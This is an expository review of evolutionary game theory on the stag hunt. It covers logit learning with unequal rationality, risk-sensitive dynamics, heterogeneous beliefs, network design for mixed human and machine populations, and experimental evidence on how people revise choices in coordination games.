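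Nax and Newton prove that this bias determines the long-run outcome. They use generalised risk dominance, which extends risk dominance to games with many players. In the running game, the generalised risk-dominant outcome is all-hare. If a game has such an outcome, it prevails at any depth of reasoning, even if depth varies between people or changes randomly over time. The result also holds for other kinds of noise, provided that players are no more likely to make an error when it would lose them more payoff.

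The answer depends on players responding to the whole of current play. In models where people see only a sample of past play, a clever player with a small sample may wrongly predict a change. Acting on that prediction can set off a move to another equilibrium.

Jonathan Newton's 2021 work lets people follow different revision rules. *The structure of interaction and modes of reasoning can shape the evolution* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Zucchiatti, 2025) reports that, in Newton's work, the risk-dominant outcome still tends to prevail among people with fixed neighbours if each person revises individually, for instance by best reply. Imitation can lead to a different outcome, because a person who copies the highest earner may switch to stag after seeing a successful group of stag hunters, even when stag is a poor reply to their own neighbours.

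In their own model, Bilancini and colleagues find that differences in reasoning can change the winner once people can also choose where to live. In each period, everyone meets either only the people at their own location or the whole population. "Fine" reasoners can choose a different action for each case. "Coarse" reasoners must use the same action in both. Errors follow the uniform-mistake rule rather than the logit rule. The long-run outcome depends on how common local meetings are:

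| Local meetings | Fine reasoners | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Any share | The types live apart. Coarse reasoners hunt hare. Fine reasoners hunt stag locally and hare globally. |
| Frequent | Few | Everyone lives together and hunts stag. |
| Frequent | Many | Everyone lives together. Coarse reasoners hunt stag. Fine reasoners hunt stag locally and hare globally. |

Fine reasoning therefore helps stag hunting when meetings are mostly global, by letting it survive locally, but can reduce it when meetings are mostly local. The comparison with logit learning is loose, because mobility matters as well as reasoning. With fixed neighbours, a few stag hunters in a hare-hunting group must bear their losses, but here they can move away and hunt together. The payoffs also differ from those in the running game. Hare hunters in this model do better among other hare hunters, whereas those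 in the running game would rather live near stag hunters.

### Who should meet whom, and who should revise more often?

In their April 2026 paper on networks with a common β, Wang and colleagues left two design questions open. One was whether more rational agents should be linked mainly to each other or to less rational agents. The other was whether more rational agents should revise more or less often.

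Four months later, Wang and colleagues partly answered the first question in their paper on humans and machines. Their result applies to a very large population in a game with a threshold of 0.3, where stag is risk-dominant. Half the population are machines with a β of 3.99 and half are humans with a β of 2, in that game's payoff units. The best design they found adds links between machines first, then links between machines and humans, and finally links between humans. With half of all possible links available, 66.2 per cent of the population hunt stag under this design, compared with 61.6 per cent when links are spread evenly and 59.4 per cent when links between humans get priority.

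The benefits are uneven. When at most a quarter of the possible links are available, the humans get no links and choose at random. The design is also only a local optimum, and it maximises the share of people who play the risk-dominant action, which in this game is better for everybody.

In the running game, the best way to pair even four people depends on the goal. Suppose two are coin tossers, two have β = 2, and each has one partner. If like is paired with like, both partners hunt hare, the risk-dominant outcome, 55 per cent of the time, and the average payoff is 2.23. In mixed pairs, both hunt hare only 38 per cent of the time, but the average payoff is 2.52. A designer should therefore keep the types apart to favour the risk-dominant outcome, but mix them to raise the average payoff. This doesn't extend to a large population that already hunts stag, where keeping the types apart can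 preserve stag hunting, as the previous section showed.

When everyone has the same β, how often each person revises does not affect the long-run shares. A person who revises twice as often makes every move and its reverse twice as often, so detailed balance still holds with the same shares. The large-population equation does not show whether revision rates matter when β is unequal, because they change the speed of the dynamic but not its rest points.

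In a small group with unequal β, revision rates do matter. Take a pair with β = 1 and β = 3. If the more rational hunter revises far more often than the other, the pair hunts hare together 71 per cent of the time and stag together 27 per cent. If the less rational hunter revises far more often, those figures fall to 64 and 20 per cent, and mismatches rise from 1.5 to 16 per cent. Frequent revision by the more rational hunter makes both kinds of coordination more common because that hunter is more likely to end a mismatch and less likely to start one.

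## What if people differ in attitude to risk or in beliefs instead?

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people act on the threshold, which stays at two thirds in the running game whatever β is. Attitude to risk changes the threshold. A hunter who enjoys a gamble may go after the stag when only a small minority does, and a cautious one may hold back even when four in five do. Differences in risk attitude can therefore make stag the long-run outcome of the running game, which no mix of β values can do. They can also leave a population permanently divided. Differences in what people believe about each other fade with time in the models below, but sometimes they determine the outcome first.

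### How risk attitude moves the threshold

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace the expected payoff of an action with its entropic risk measure:

value = (1/ρ) ln E[exp(ρ × payoff)]

Here E is the average over the people one might meet, and ρ is the risk parameter (β in the paper). At ρ = 0 the value is the ordinary expected payoff. A positive ρ gives extra weight to good outcomes, which makes a person risk-seeking, and a negative ρ gives extra weight to bad ones. For small ρ the value is roughly the mean payoff plus ρ/2 times its variance.

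Stag is much riskier than hare because it pays 4 or 0, while hare pays 3 or 2. Against an even split, stag's payoff has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, and hare's has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25. A modest taste for variance is enough to close the 0.5 gap in mean payoff.

| ρ | Value of stag against an even split | Value of hare against an even split | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 | 2.38 | 96.5% |
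| −0.5 | 1.13 | 2.44 | 87.8% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 66.7% |
| 0.28 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.87 | 2.56 | 37.1% |
| 2 | 3.65 | 2.72 | 2.0% |

The threshold is the share of stag hunters at which the two values are equal. For a general stag hunt it is

(exp(ρd) − exp(ρb)) / (exp(ρa) − exp(ρc) + exp(ρd) − exp(ρb))

which is the familiar threshold formula with each payoff π replaced by exp(ρπ). In the running game, writing y for exp(ρ), it simplifies to (1 + y)/(1 + y + y³). This equals one half when y³ = y + 1, so y ≈ 1.325 and ρ ≈ 0.28. All-stag and all-hare remain equilibria at every ρ, because someone who knows what everybody else will do faces no risk.

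Like β, the risk parameter ρ has units, so doubling every payoff halves the ρ that brings the threshold to one half, from 0.28 to 0.14. The bonus of 10 that each person receives whenever the other hunts stag made no difference to risk-neutral hunters, but it matters once attitudes to risk differ. With the original payoffs, it lowers the ρ that brings the threshold to one half from 0.28 to about 0.06, because a risk-seeking hunter thinks mostly about the case in which the other hunts stag, and the bonus gives that case even more weight. For a risk-averse hunter with ρ = −0.5, the bonus raises the threshold from 87.8 to 99.9 per cent, because this hunter worries about the case in which the other hunts hare, where hunting stag still earns nothing.

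### When everyone has the same attitude

Under the uniform-mistake rule, which counts only errors, a large population favours all-stag in the long run if the threshold is below one half and all-hare if it is above. In the running game, the favoured outcome changes at ρ ≈ 0.28.

An earlier paper, *Risk attitudes and risk dominance in the long run* (Nax and Newton, 2019), covers risk attitudes of any form. In its model, people judge payoffs by a utility function, which is concave for someone averse to risk and convex for someone who seeks it. An action stays risk-dominant under every concave utility function exactly when it is both risk-dominant and maximin at the original payoffs. It stays risk-dominant under every convex one exactly when it is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant at those payoffs. In the running game, hare is risk-dominant and maximin but not payoff-dominant, so it stays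 risk-dominant under any form of risk aversion but loses risk dominance under some forms of risk-seeking. Nax and Newton also use the result to reinterpret Ryoji Sawa and Jiabin Wu's finding that loss aversion favours outcomes that are both risk-dominant and maximin. The concavity of the utility functions explains the finding, which doesn't depend on people treating losses differently from gains.

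Logit choice needs a separate argument because the size of each loss matters. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that it too has a single cutoff, above which the population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium and below which it selects the maximin one. The cutoff is the ρ at which stag's advantage in value, averaged over all shares from 0 to 1, is zero. For the running game, the cutoff satisfies y³ = y + 2, which gives ρ ≈ 0.42.

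The logit cutoff is higher because risk attitude doesn't change the losses at the two ends: the first person to leave all-hare still loses 2, and the first to leave all-stag still loses 1. At ρ = 0.35, the threshold is 46 per cent. Leaving all-hare therefore requires errors by 46 per cent of the group, and leaving all-stag requires errors by 54 per cent, so uniform mistakes select stag. But the total loss from the errors needed to leave all-hare is about 0.38 per member of the group, against 0.30 for all-stag, so logit choice selects hare. For ρ between 0.28 and 0.42, the long-run outcome depends on whether people make uniform or logit mistakes.

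The order of limits matters in these theorems. Noise goes to zero first, with the population size held fixed, and the population must then be large enough. The required size depends on ρ and can grow without bound near the cutoff. In the running game, groups of nine or more favour all-stag at ρ = 0.5, but at ρ = 0.45 groups need at least 18 players. The noise limit is less of a worry here than usual. When everyone shares one ρ, the risk-adjusted payoffs still have a potential, so if all-stag is the more common of the two uniform outcomes at one positive β, it is the more common at every positive β.

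If one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, a large enough population settles on it under both rules, whatever its attitude to risk, ρ. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an action that earns 4 against itself and 1 otherwise, when the alternative earns 2 against itself and 0 otherwise. The first action has the best possible payoff and the better worst case, so risk-seeking and risk-averse players both favour it. A stag hunt never has this property, because a lone stag hunter always does worse than any hare hunter. Every stag hunt therefore has a cutoff value of ρ at which the outcome changes. If a joint stag hunt pays 6, the cutoff under uniform mistakes is about −0.12, so a little risk aversion sends the population back to hare, although stag is risk-dominant by the usual definition.

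With more than two actions, Mohammadi and colleagues treat only uniform mistakes. They show that a large population selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium once ρ exceeds ln 2 divided by the gap between that equilibrium's payoff and the best payoff any other action can earn. This bound is sufficient but not tight. In the running game the gap is 1, so the bound is 0.69, more than twice the true cutoff.

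They also consider two populations in which people meet only members of the other population, and the two may have different risk parameters. In one simulated example, each population has 100 people and the two prefer different outcomes. As the first population becomes more risk-seeking, more runs end at the outcome it prefers, and the point at which this happens also depends on the second population's risk parameter. For logit choice with two populations, they prove a result only for the easy case, in which one equilibrium is both safer and better for everyone, and the other cases remain open.

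### A population that splits

Suppose that a share p of a single population is more risk-seeking than the rest, but everyone faces the same payoffs and meets everyone else at random. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) show in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* that such a population can settle into a "polarised" state, where the risk-seeking group hunts stag and the others hunt hare.

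Let τ₁ be the threshold of the risk-seeking group and τ₂ the higher threshold of the rest. In the split state the share of stag hunters is p, so nobody wants to switch if p lies between τ₁ and τ₂. For the split to be the only long-run outcome under uniform mistakes, it must also be easier to enter than to leave, from both sides. In a population of N people:

- Going from all-hare to the split takes about τ₁N errors, after which the other risk-seekers follow willingly. Going back takes (p − τ₁)N.
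- Going from all-stag to the split takes about (1 − τ₂)N errors, and going back takes (τ₂ − p)N.

Both entries are easier than the matching exits when

2τ₁ < p < 2τ₂ − 1

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this is the exact condition in a large population, except for ties at the boundaries. A value of p can satisfy it only if the two thresholds differ by more than one half, so small differences in temperament can't produce a lasting split.

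Their worked example uses the running game. Thirty per cent of people have ρ = 2 and a threshold of 2 per cent, and 70 per cent have ρ = −0.5 and a threshold of 88 per cent. The condition holds for any p between 4 and 76 per cent, and 30 per cent is well inside that range. In a group of 100, moving from all-hare to the split takes three errors and moving back takes 28. Moving from all-stag to the split takes 13 errors and moving back takes 58.

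The average payoff in the split is 1.97, compared with 2 if everyone hunted hare and 4 if everyone hunted stag. Only the risk-seekers do worse than they would if everyone hunted hare. They average 1.2 each, because seven times in ten they meet a hare hunter and get nothing. The hare hunters average 2.3, slightly more than they would get if everyone hunted hare.

Whether the split is worse than all-hare depends on whose valuation counts. Mohammadi and colleagues measure welfare by average expected payoff. By the players' own risk-adjusted valuations, the risk-seekers rate their position at 3.4 and the hare hunters rate theirs at 2.25, so both groups prefer the split to all-hare. This follows from the payoffs, because hare always yields at least 2 in this game, and anyone who chooses stag over it must value stag at more than 2. All-stag is better than the split for everyone on either measure,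 because it gives each player 4 for certain, the highest payoff in the game.

A larger group of risk-seekers would raise the average payoff. With half the population at ρ = 2, the split would yield 2.25.

The average risk parameter is a poor guide to which outcome a population settles on. If 40 per cent of people in a large population have ρ = 2 and the rest have ρ = −0.5, the average is 0.5. That population stays split, although it would select all-stag if everyone had ρ = 0.5.

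Since the paper assumes uniform mistakes, a general condition for logit choice remains to be shown, but the example does seem to carry over. At a common high β, the errors needed to move the population from all-hare to the split lose about 0.009 in value per member, and those needed to move it from all-stag to the split lose about 0.054. Leaving the split requires a loss of 0.19 toward hare and 0.59 toward stag. Since both of these losses are larger than either loss on the way in, the split is the only stochastically stable outcome in a large population, under a standard criterion by Glenn Ellison.

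### Changing attitudes on purpose

Mohammadi and colleagues then ask what a planner could do by making some people more risk-seeking, without changing payoffs or telling anyone how to act. They mainly have in mind artificial agents, whose attitude to risk a designer can set. The planner controls the share of people whose ρ rises and the size of the rise, called the intensity.

In the running game, every hunter in a risk-neutral population has a threshold of two thirds. If a share p of them switches to a new threshold, all-stag becomes the only long-run outcome of a large population under uniform mistakes if two conditions hold: p must be more than one third, and the new threshold must be below one third or p/2, whichever is higher.

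The first condition comes from the hunters the planner leaves unchanged. Suppose the changed hunters, a share p of the population, hunt stag and the others hunt hare. The others will find stag worthwhile only once another 2/3 − p of the population hunts it by mistake, while mistakes by one third of the population are enough to undo all-stag. The upward move is therefore easier than the downward one only if p is above one third. Making the changed hunters more extreme doesn't affect this calculation, because they already hunt stag.

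The second condition sets a minimum intensity. If the planner changes up to two thirds of people, the changed hunters need a ρ of at least about 0.57. Beyond two thirds, the minimum falls as the share grows, to about 0.45 when the planner changes 80 per cent of people, but it never falls below 0.28, the cutoff for a uniform population. The planner can therefore trade share against intensity to some extent, but each has a minimum that applies however large the other is.

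In a group of 100, raising 34 people to ρ = 2 is enough. If newcomers with ρ = 2 join instead, 51 are needed, because they must outweigh all 100 of the original cautious hunters.

A half-finished programme can do harm. If the changed hunters have ρ = 2, changing between 4 and 33 per cent of the population moves it from all-hare to a split in which the average payoff is below 2. The average is lowest, at 1.92, when the planner has changed one person in six. A planner who raised the share gradually would see average payoffs fall before they rose, and might well give up. Mohammadi and colleagues don't estimate how long the population would take to respond at each stage, which would matter a good deal to anyone trying this.

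### Beliefs that start apart

People may also have the same attitude to risk and be equally rational but differ in what they expect others to do. Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, study this under smooth fictitious play. Each agent holds a belief about how often the other population hunts stag, responds to it by logit choice, and updates it by averaging in what that population did. The agents share one β and differ only in their starting beliefs.

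In their stag hunt, stag earns 4 against stag and 0 against hare, while hare earns 2 against stag and 1 against hare. Two populations play against each other with β = 10, and people on each side believe, on average, that 30 per cent of the other side hunt stag. Both populations end up at hare when the standard deviation of these beliefs is about 2 percentage points, but at stag when it is 10 points. Simulations with 1,000 agents in each population gave the same result.

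A simpler case shows why. The payoff advantage of stag in this game is 3x − 1, so if everyone believes x = 0.3, each agent hunts stag with probability 26.9 per cent. This is below the 30 per cent they expected, so beliefs drift down. If half believe 0.2 and half believe 0.4, the pessimists hunt stag 1.8 per cent of the time and the optimists 88.1 per cent. The average is 45 per cent, well above the average expectation of 30 per cent, so beliefs drift up. The optimists are above the threshold, so they mostly hunt stag, and the pessimists raise their beliefs when they observe this.

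Hu and colleagues also map the starting points that lead to each outcome at β = 5, and find that the basin of all-stag grows as initial beliefs become more spread out. The maps use an approximation that keeps only the mean and variance of beliefs.

They conclude that varied beliefs help a population reach the better equilibrium. That holds for their payoffs because a spread of beliefs favours whichever action needs only a minority to make it worthwhile, not because stag is the better outcome. In their game that action is stag, with a threshold of one third. They describe hare as risk-dominant, but against an even split stag earns 2 and hare earns 1.5, so stag is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The running game is the exact mirror image, with a threshold of two thirds, so the effect there is reversed. Suppose β = 10 and the average belief is that 70 per cent hunt stag. If everyone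 holds that belief, 73 per cent hunt stag and the population moves towards all-stag. If half believe 60 per cent and half believe 80, only 55 per cent hunt stag and the population moves towards all-hare.

The differences themselves don't last. Everyone averages in the same observations, so beliefs converge, and the variance after t rounds is

((λ + 1)/(λ + t + 1))² × initial variance

where λ is the number of rounds of observation that the initial belief is worth. With λ = 10, as in the example, the spread halves in 11 rounds. Hu and colleagues prove this for any payoffs, and any resting point the population reaches is a logit equilibrium, just as it would be if beliefs had been equal from the start. The initial spread can only affect which one it reaches.

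Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, study a different learning rule, in which agents track how much better each action would have done and choose by applying the logit rule to these regrets. Differences between agents vanish here too, though simulations suggest they may still influence which equilibrium the population selects. However, Hu and colleagues note that differences can persist under Q-learning, and that beliefs may never converge if each agent keeps meeting the same partner instead of observing the whole population.

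### Careless hunters and bold ones

Unequal rationality falls between these two cases because it lasts, as differences in risk attitude do, but leaves everyone with the same threshold. The result that a well-mixed population has at most three logit equilibria depends on every response curve bending at that shared threshold. When risk parameters differ, the curves bend in different places. If everyone in the 30–70 population above has β = 5, the logit dynamic has five rest points. Three of them are stable, with 0.005, 29.6 and 99.0 per cent of people hunting stag. The first is very fragile, since the population moves to the second once about 0.25 per cent of people hunt stag.

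The split has about as many stag hunters as the population in which half the people toss coins and half have β = 8. But the stag hunters in the split are nearly always the same people, whereas which coin tossers hunt stag changes all the time.

The two populations also respond differently when everyone becomes more careful. If the coin tossers' β rises to 8, they all hunt hare, and the average payoff rises slightly to 2. In the split population, each hunter is already doing what he or she prefers, so a higher β only makes the division firmer.

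## How well does logit learning describe people in experiments?

Logit learning describes fairly well how people revise their choices in coordination experiments, but not how they make their first choices. In two large experiments, people chose the best reply to the previous round more than 90% of the time, and in one of them, errors that lost more payoff were clearly rarer. But people hunt stag more often when the joint hunt pays much better than hare, even if no individual's incentive has changed. Their errors come in runs, and they tend to err toward the outcome they prefer. The value of β that fits their behaviour depends on the setting.

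### Raising the stakes at a fixed threshold

In 2001, Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck compared three stag hunts with the same threshold of 80 per cent. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds, with partners drawn at random from the group. A joint stag hunt always paid 45 and a lone stag hunter got nothing, so only the payoffs from hare differed:

| Hare against stag | Hare against hare | Payoff advantage of stag | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
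|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 12 | 15(x − 0.8) | 75% | 71% |
| 40 | 20 | 25(x − 0.8) | 70% | 55% |
| 35 | 40 | 50(x − 0.8) | 53% | 31% |

The shares come from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), which pooled these data with data from seven other experiments. The top row also includes people from a 2012 experiment that used a game with the same proportions.

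This is a direct test of logit choice because moving from the second game to the third doubles the payoff advantage at every x, which should affect choices in the same way as doubling β. All three games started below the threshold on average, so larger gains from choosing well should move people to hare faster under logit choice but make no difference under uniform mistakes. Between rounds 1 and 8, the share hunting stag fell by 15 percentage points in the second game and by 22 in the third, as logit choice predicts.

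Logit choice fits the first round less well. If everyone has the same expectations, a logit chooser hunts stag more than half the time only when expecting more than 80 per cent of the others to do so. Someone with that expectation should hunt stag even more often when the stakes double. The share hunting stag should therefore have risen from 70 per cent in the second game to 84 per cent in the third, but it was only 53 per cent.

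One possible reason is that people had so little to gain from everyone hunting stag in the third game. All-stag paid 33 more than all-hare in the first game, 25 more in the second and only 5 more in the third. Logit choice can't account for this effect, because it depends on stag's payoff advantage given what others do, which the gap between the two equilibria doesn't affect.

Silva discusses two games from a 2022 paper by Kendall that separate the two explanations. In both, a person loses 11 by leaving all-stag and 13 by leaving all-hare, so the threshold and the stakes are the same. The measures Silva gives for the games imply that all-stag pays 1 more than all-hare in one game and 71 more in the other. Logit choosers with the same beliefs would play both games alike, but these players did not:

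| Gap between all-stag and all-hare | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 50% |
| 71 | 81% | 88% |

Logit learning can still account for part of this. It describes how people respond to what others are doing, but not what they expect before the first round. If a large gap makes people more hopeful at the start, more groups begin far enough above the threshold to stay at stag. The revision rule could then be right even though the outcome depends on payoffs that the rule leaves out.

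Silva proposes a different rule, the ratio of stag's attractiveness judged by its best payoff to hare's attractiveness judged by risk. Silva calculates both with the logit formula, after rescaling each game so that hunting stag together is worth 1 and hunting it alone is worth 0. A ratio above 1 favours stag. The ratio is 1.11 in the running game and rises to 1.36 when each person earns 10 more whenever the other hunts stag. Across ten experiments with 33 different games, Silva found that this ratio predicted choices better than risk dominance did, although groups seemed to need a ratio well above 1 to settle on stag. A drawback of the rescaling is that the rule gives the same prediction however large the stakes are.

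### Eighteen old treatments and sixteen new games

Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight experiments with 970 participants and 18 treatments. Hare was risk-dominant in 14 treatments and stag in two. By round 8, stag was more common where the threshold was lower, and nearly everyone hunted it in the two treatments where it was risk-dominant. In the other treatments, the share hunting stag ranged from zero to 90 per cent.

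The 90 per cent comes from a single session in a 1995 experiment by Paul Straub, in which ten people played with the running game's threshold of two thirds. Differences in design may explain some of this variation. Among treatments with a threshold of 80 per cent, stag was more common when the same two people could expect to meet more often.

Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment. In each of 15 rounds, people met a new partner and played sixteen stag hunts at once. Partners always earned 90 points each if both hunted stag and 60 each if both hunted hare. The other two payoffs varied, so that a person lost 5, 25, 45 or 65 points by switching to hare when their partner hunted stag, and 20, 30, 40 or 50 by switching to stag when their partner hunted hare. One randomly chosen game in one round determined each person's pay.

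The payoff advantage in the game with losses of 25 and 50 is 25 times that in the running game. The share of people who hunted stag in it fell from 44 per cent in round 1 to 10 per cent in round 15.

Treating each game's final share of stag hunters as a logit equilibrium gives a β for that game, and the median across the sixteen games is 0.052 per point. The table compares the results of all sixteen games with what the logit dynamic predicts using this single value. The first figure is the percentage of people hunting stag in round 15. The figure in brackets is the percentage at which the dynamic settles when it starts from the first-round share.

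| Loss from leaving all-stag | Leaving all-hare loses 20 | Loses 30 | Loses 40 | Loses 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 (36) | 21 (25) | 11 (15) | 9 (9) |
| 25 | 84 (58) | 36 (39) | 20 (19) | 10 (10) |
| 45 | 96 (87) | 80 (86) | 40 (83) | 19 (12) |
| 65 | 97 (96) | 96 (96) | 91 (96) | 57 (96) |

The model's prediction is within 10 percentage points of the observed result in twelve of the sixteen games. Its average error is 10 points, compared with 21 for a rule that predicts everyone will choose the risk-dominant action. This is a good result for a model with one free parameter, though that parameter was fitted to the same data.

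Logit learning also gets some games wrong. In the game with losses of 45 and 40, stag is slightly risk-dominant and logit predicts that it will spread, but its share fell from 59 to 40 per cent. In the game with losses of 65 and 50, stag averaged 57 per cent, but its share was above 90 per cent in one session and below 20 in another. At β = 0.052, this game has two stable equilibria, with stag at 96 and 17 per cent. But a group would have to start below about 26 per cent to reach the lower one, and 63 per cent of people hunted stag in round 1. The model therefore predicts that groups would keep hunting stag, but some gave it up.

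Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to hunt stag. That is true of the data as a whole, but in the last round of this experiment risk dominance came close to being both. A majority hunted stag in seven of the eight games where stag was risk-dominant and in none of the other eight, although exactly half did in one of those.

They also checked whether attitudes to risk explained the results. In some sessions, points raised a player's chance of winning a fixed $35 prize instead of being converted into money. Someone who maximises expected utility then has no reason to be cautious about risking points. By the last round, these sessions did not differ significantly from the others. Risk attitudes can change the long-run outcome in theory, but they don't seem to have driven behaviour here.

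### One game at a time

The same β does not describe people who play only one of these games. Dal Bó and colleagues ran extra sessions with the game in which a player loses 25 by leaving all-stag and 40 by leaving all-hare. Stag fell to 20 per cent when this was one of sixteen games, but when it was the only game, stag became more common with experience and reached high levels, even though hare is risk-dominant.

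Logit learning allows this only if β is above 0.114 per point, because the game has no stag equilibrium below that. People playing one game would need to be more than twice as responsive to payoffs as people playing sixteen. This is plausible if β partly reflects attention, since someone with one decision can look at it more carefully.

However, when Dal Bó and colleagues tried to make the single game harder by adding three actions between stag and hare, which gave it five equilibria, people unexpectedly behaved much as they had with two actions. The presence of other games may be what matters, rather than the difficulty of the one being played. In either case, an analyst who estimated β in the sixteen-game setting would have wrongly predicted that stag hunting must collapse in the single game.

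### Could any behaviour refute the model?

Haile and colleagues showed that quantal response models with unrestricted payoff shocks can fit any behaviour in a single game. Logit with one β is much more restrictive. In the running game, either less than half or more than 88 per cent of the population hunts stag at each stable equilibrium, so a well-mixed group that stayed at 70 per cent would contradict the model.

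A single average is weak evidence, because it may combine groups that have settled on different outcomes or are still changing. In the second of Battalio's games, the 55 per cent average in round 8 includes groups with one stag hunter among eight players and groups with seven. Neither figure on its own shows where a group will end up.

A test across several games is stricter because the analyst can't choose a new β for each. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt took this approach in *An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination*. In their main game, each player picks an effort level and pays for it, but everyone's return depends on the lowest effort in the group. With two effort levels, this is a stag hunt. As long as effort remains worthwhile, raising its cost changes neither the Nash equilibria nor the best replies to others' choices, yet people chose lower effort when it cost more.

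A model with one noise parameter, which maximises the potential plus a term for randomness, fitted average play in the final rounds. Goeree and Holt then used the parameter value estimated from two-person games to predict play in other games. This is the right way to answer the objection that the model can fit any data, because the prediction can fail. Kendall's two games provide a similar test, which logit fails unless people begin with different expectations.

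### Are costlier errors rarer?

Group outcomes test logit choice only indirectly, because different choice rules can produce the same outcome. A more direct test is to record every choice that was not a best reply and measure how much payoff the player lost.

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, placed 20 people at a time in a ring, each linked to four others. Half were assigned red as their type's colour and half blue. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue, earning 1 for each neighbour who made the same choice and a bonus for choosing their own type's colour. Players had to choose between coordinating and holding out, as in a stag hunt, but the game differs from a stag hunt because neither colour is better for everybody.

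People saw only their neighbours' last choices, and 96 per cent of their decisions were best replies to those choices. The rest followed the logit pattern, with errors becoming rarer the more they reduced the payoff. The best-fitting β was 1.5 per unit of payoff. At that value, a person makes an error that loses one unit about 18 per cent of the time, and one that loses three about 1 per cent of the time.

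With these error rates, the model correctly predicted how whole groups behaved. In the first study, each person had two neighbours of each type, so when everyone chose their own colour, nobody wanted to switch. With a bonus of 1, switching lowered a person's payoff by only 1, and the model predicts that frequent errors will soon turn the whole ring a single colour. With a bonus of 3, switching lowered it by 3, and the model predicts that the mixed pattern will last. Each prediction held in all three groups that played that version. Best reply without errors predicts that the mixed pattern lasts in both versions.

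In the second study, everyone's neighbours were of the opposite type. Because all 20 people revised at once, both versions of the model predicted that groups would start with everyone mismatched and switching colour every round. With a bonus of 1, the logit model predicted that this would continue for all 150 rounds, but real groups hardly did it. People noticed the pattern and stopped assuming that their neighbours would repeat their last choice, and all three groups soon settled on one colour.

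So the model failed where the expectations it attributed to people became absurd. Changing β could not fix this, because the error was in those expectations. Log-linear learning has less of this problem because only one person revises at a time, while the others do repeat their last choices.

### Errors that lean and errors that last

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found behaviour that fits logit less well. They ran twelve sessions, each with 20 people who all interacted with each other over 200 rounds. Everyone wanted to coordinate, but group A preferred to coordinate on action *a* and group B on *b*. More than 92 per cent of choices were best replies to the previous round.

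In a statistical model of the errors, a higher payoff from the best reply generally made errors rarer, but a higher payoff from the error did not make them more common. Logit requires both effects, and no session showed both. However, this test is less decisive than it looks, because the two effects are hard to separate. When someone else switches from *b* to *a*, the payoff from *a* rises and the payoff from *b* falls by amounts in a fixed ratio, so for a given group and best reply the two payoffs always change together.

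The direction of errors is more revealing. In the first of the three games, people made these shares of errors:

| | Best reply is the group's favourite | Best reply is the other group's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| Group B | 9.4% | 20.9% |

People erred much more often when erring meant choosing the action they wanted everyone to take. Logit explains some of this, because people have less to lose by abandoning a convention they dislike. If everyone else chooses *a*, a member of group A loses 57 points by erring, while a member of group B loses only 33. With a β of 0.04 per point, the predicted error rate is 21 per cent for group B, close to the observed rate, but 9 per cent for group A. Group A erred only 2.3 per cent of the time, even though that figure includes any rounds in which each group kept to its own favourite and a player would lose only about 10 points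 by erring.

When people have only two actions, it is hard to tell whether an error is an attempt to change the convention. In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues gave people several ways to divide a payoff, so someone who made an error could ask for more than the best reply or for less. Errors depended on payoffs, and 83 per cent of them could be read as intentional, meaning that the person asked for more. Nobody knew what the other side could earn, so a sense of fair division can't have produced the pattern.

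In theory, whether errors are intentional can matter as much as whether they depend on payoffs. Hwang and colleagues show that logit errors lead to an equal division in the long run if they are all intentional, and to a different division if they are not. Uniform errors, which don't depend on payoffs, lead to two other divisions, one if they are all intentional and another if they are not.

In a stag hunt, everyone prefers the same outcome. If people's mistakes lean towards the outcome they want, hare hunters should try stag more often than logit predicts, and stag hunters should try hare less often. In the running game, the mistakes needed to escape all-hare lose four times as much payoff in total as those needed to escape all-stag. A lean towards stag would therefore make all-stag the long-run outcome if β were more than four times as high when stag is the best reply as when hare is. Nobody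 has shown a lean that large in a stag hunt, and the experiments above used games in which people disagreed about the best outcome.

*Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* (Frey, Corten and Buskens, 2012) reports a network experiment in which experienced players coordinated on the better equilibrium even though the other was risk-dominant. Players' reactions when someone left an established equilibrium also cast doubt on the idea that noise favours the risk-dominant one. Among inexperienced players, the pattern of links did not affect how likely a group was to reach the better equilibrium.

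Errors also last longer than logit choice implies. In Lim and Neary's first game, people who had just made an error made another in the next round 53 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who had not. At that rate, a run of errors lasts about two rounds on average. Some participants said afterwards that they had been signalling unhappiness with the current outcome.

Runs of errors make it easier for a group to leave an equilibrium, because several people's deviations are more likely to overlap. The formulas for long-run shares treat every revision as a fresh draw, so they may understate how often real groups switch equilibria. In the running game, runs of errors would help a group leave either outcome. If people persisted only when they deviated from hare to stag, in the hope that others would join them, runs would favour stag.

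### How much do people differ?

A few people with a lasting taste for the other action, or a low β, would also produce runs of errors. Lim and Neary's results rule out the simplest alternative, in which everyone errs independently and at the same rate. But they don't show whether the runs come from stable differences between people or from short episodes of protest that anyone might have.

Camerer and Ho (1998), in *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games*, looked for stable differences between players by dividing them into two segments, each with its own learning parameters. They used two kinds of coordination game, with payoffs that depend on either the lowest or the middle choice in the group. The players differed, and their parameters changed only slightly over time. The logit formula generally fitted better than a rule based on powers of each action's attraction,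 and never fitted worse.

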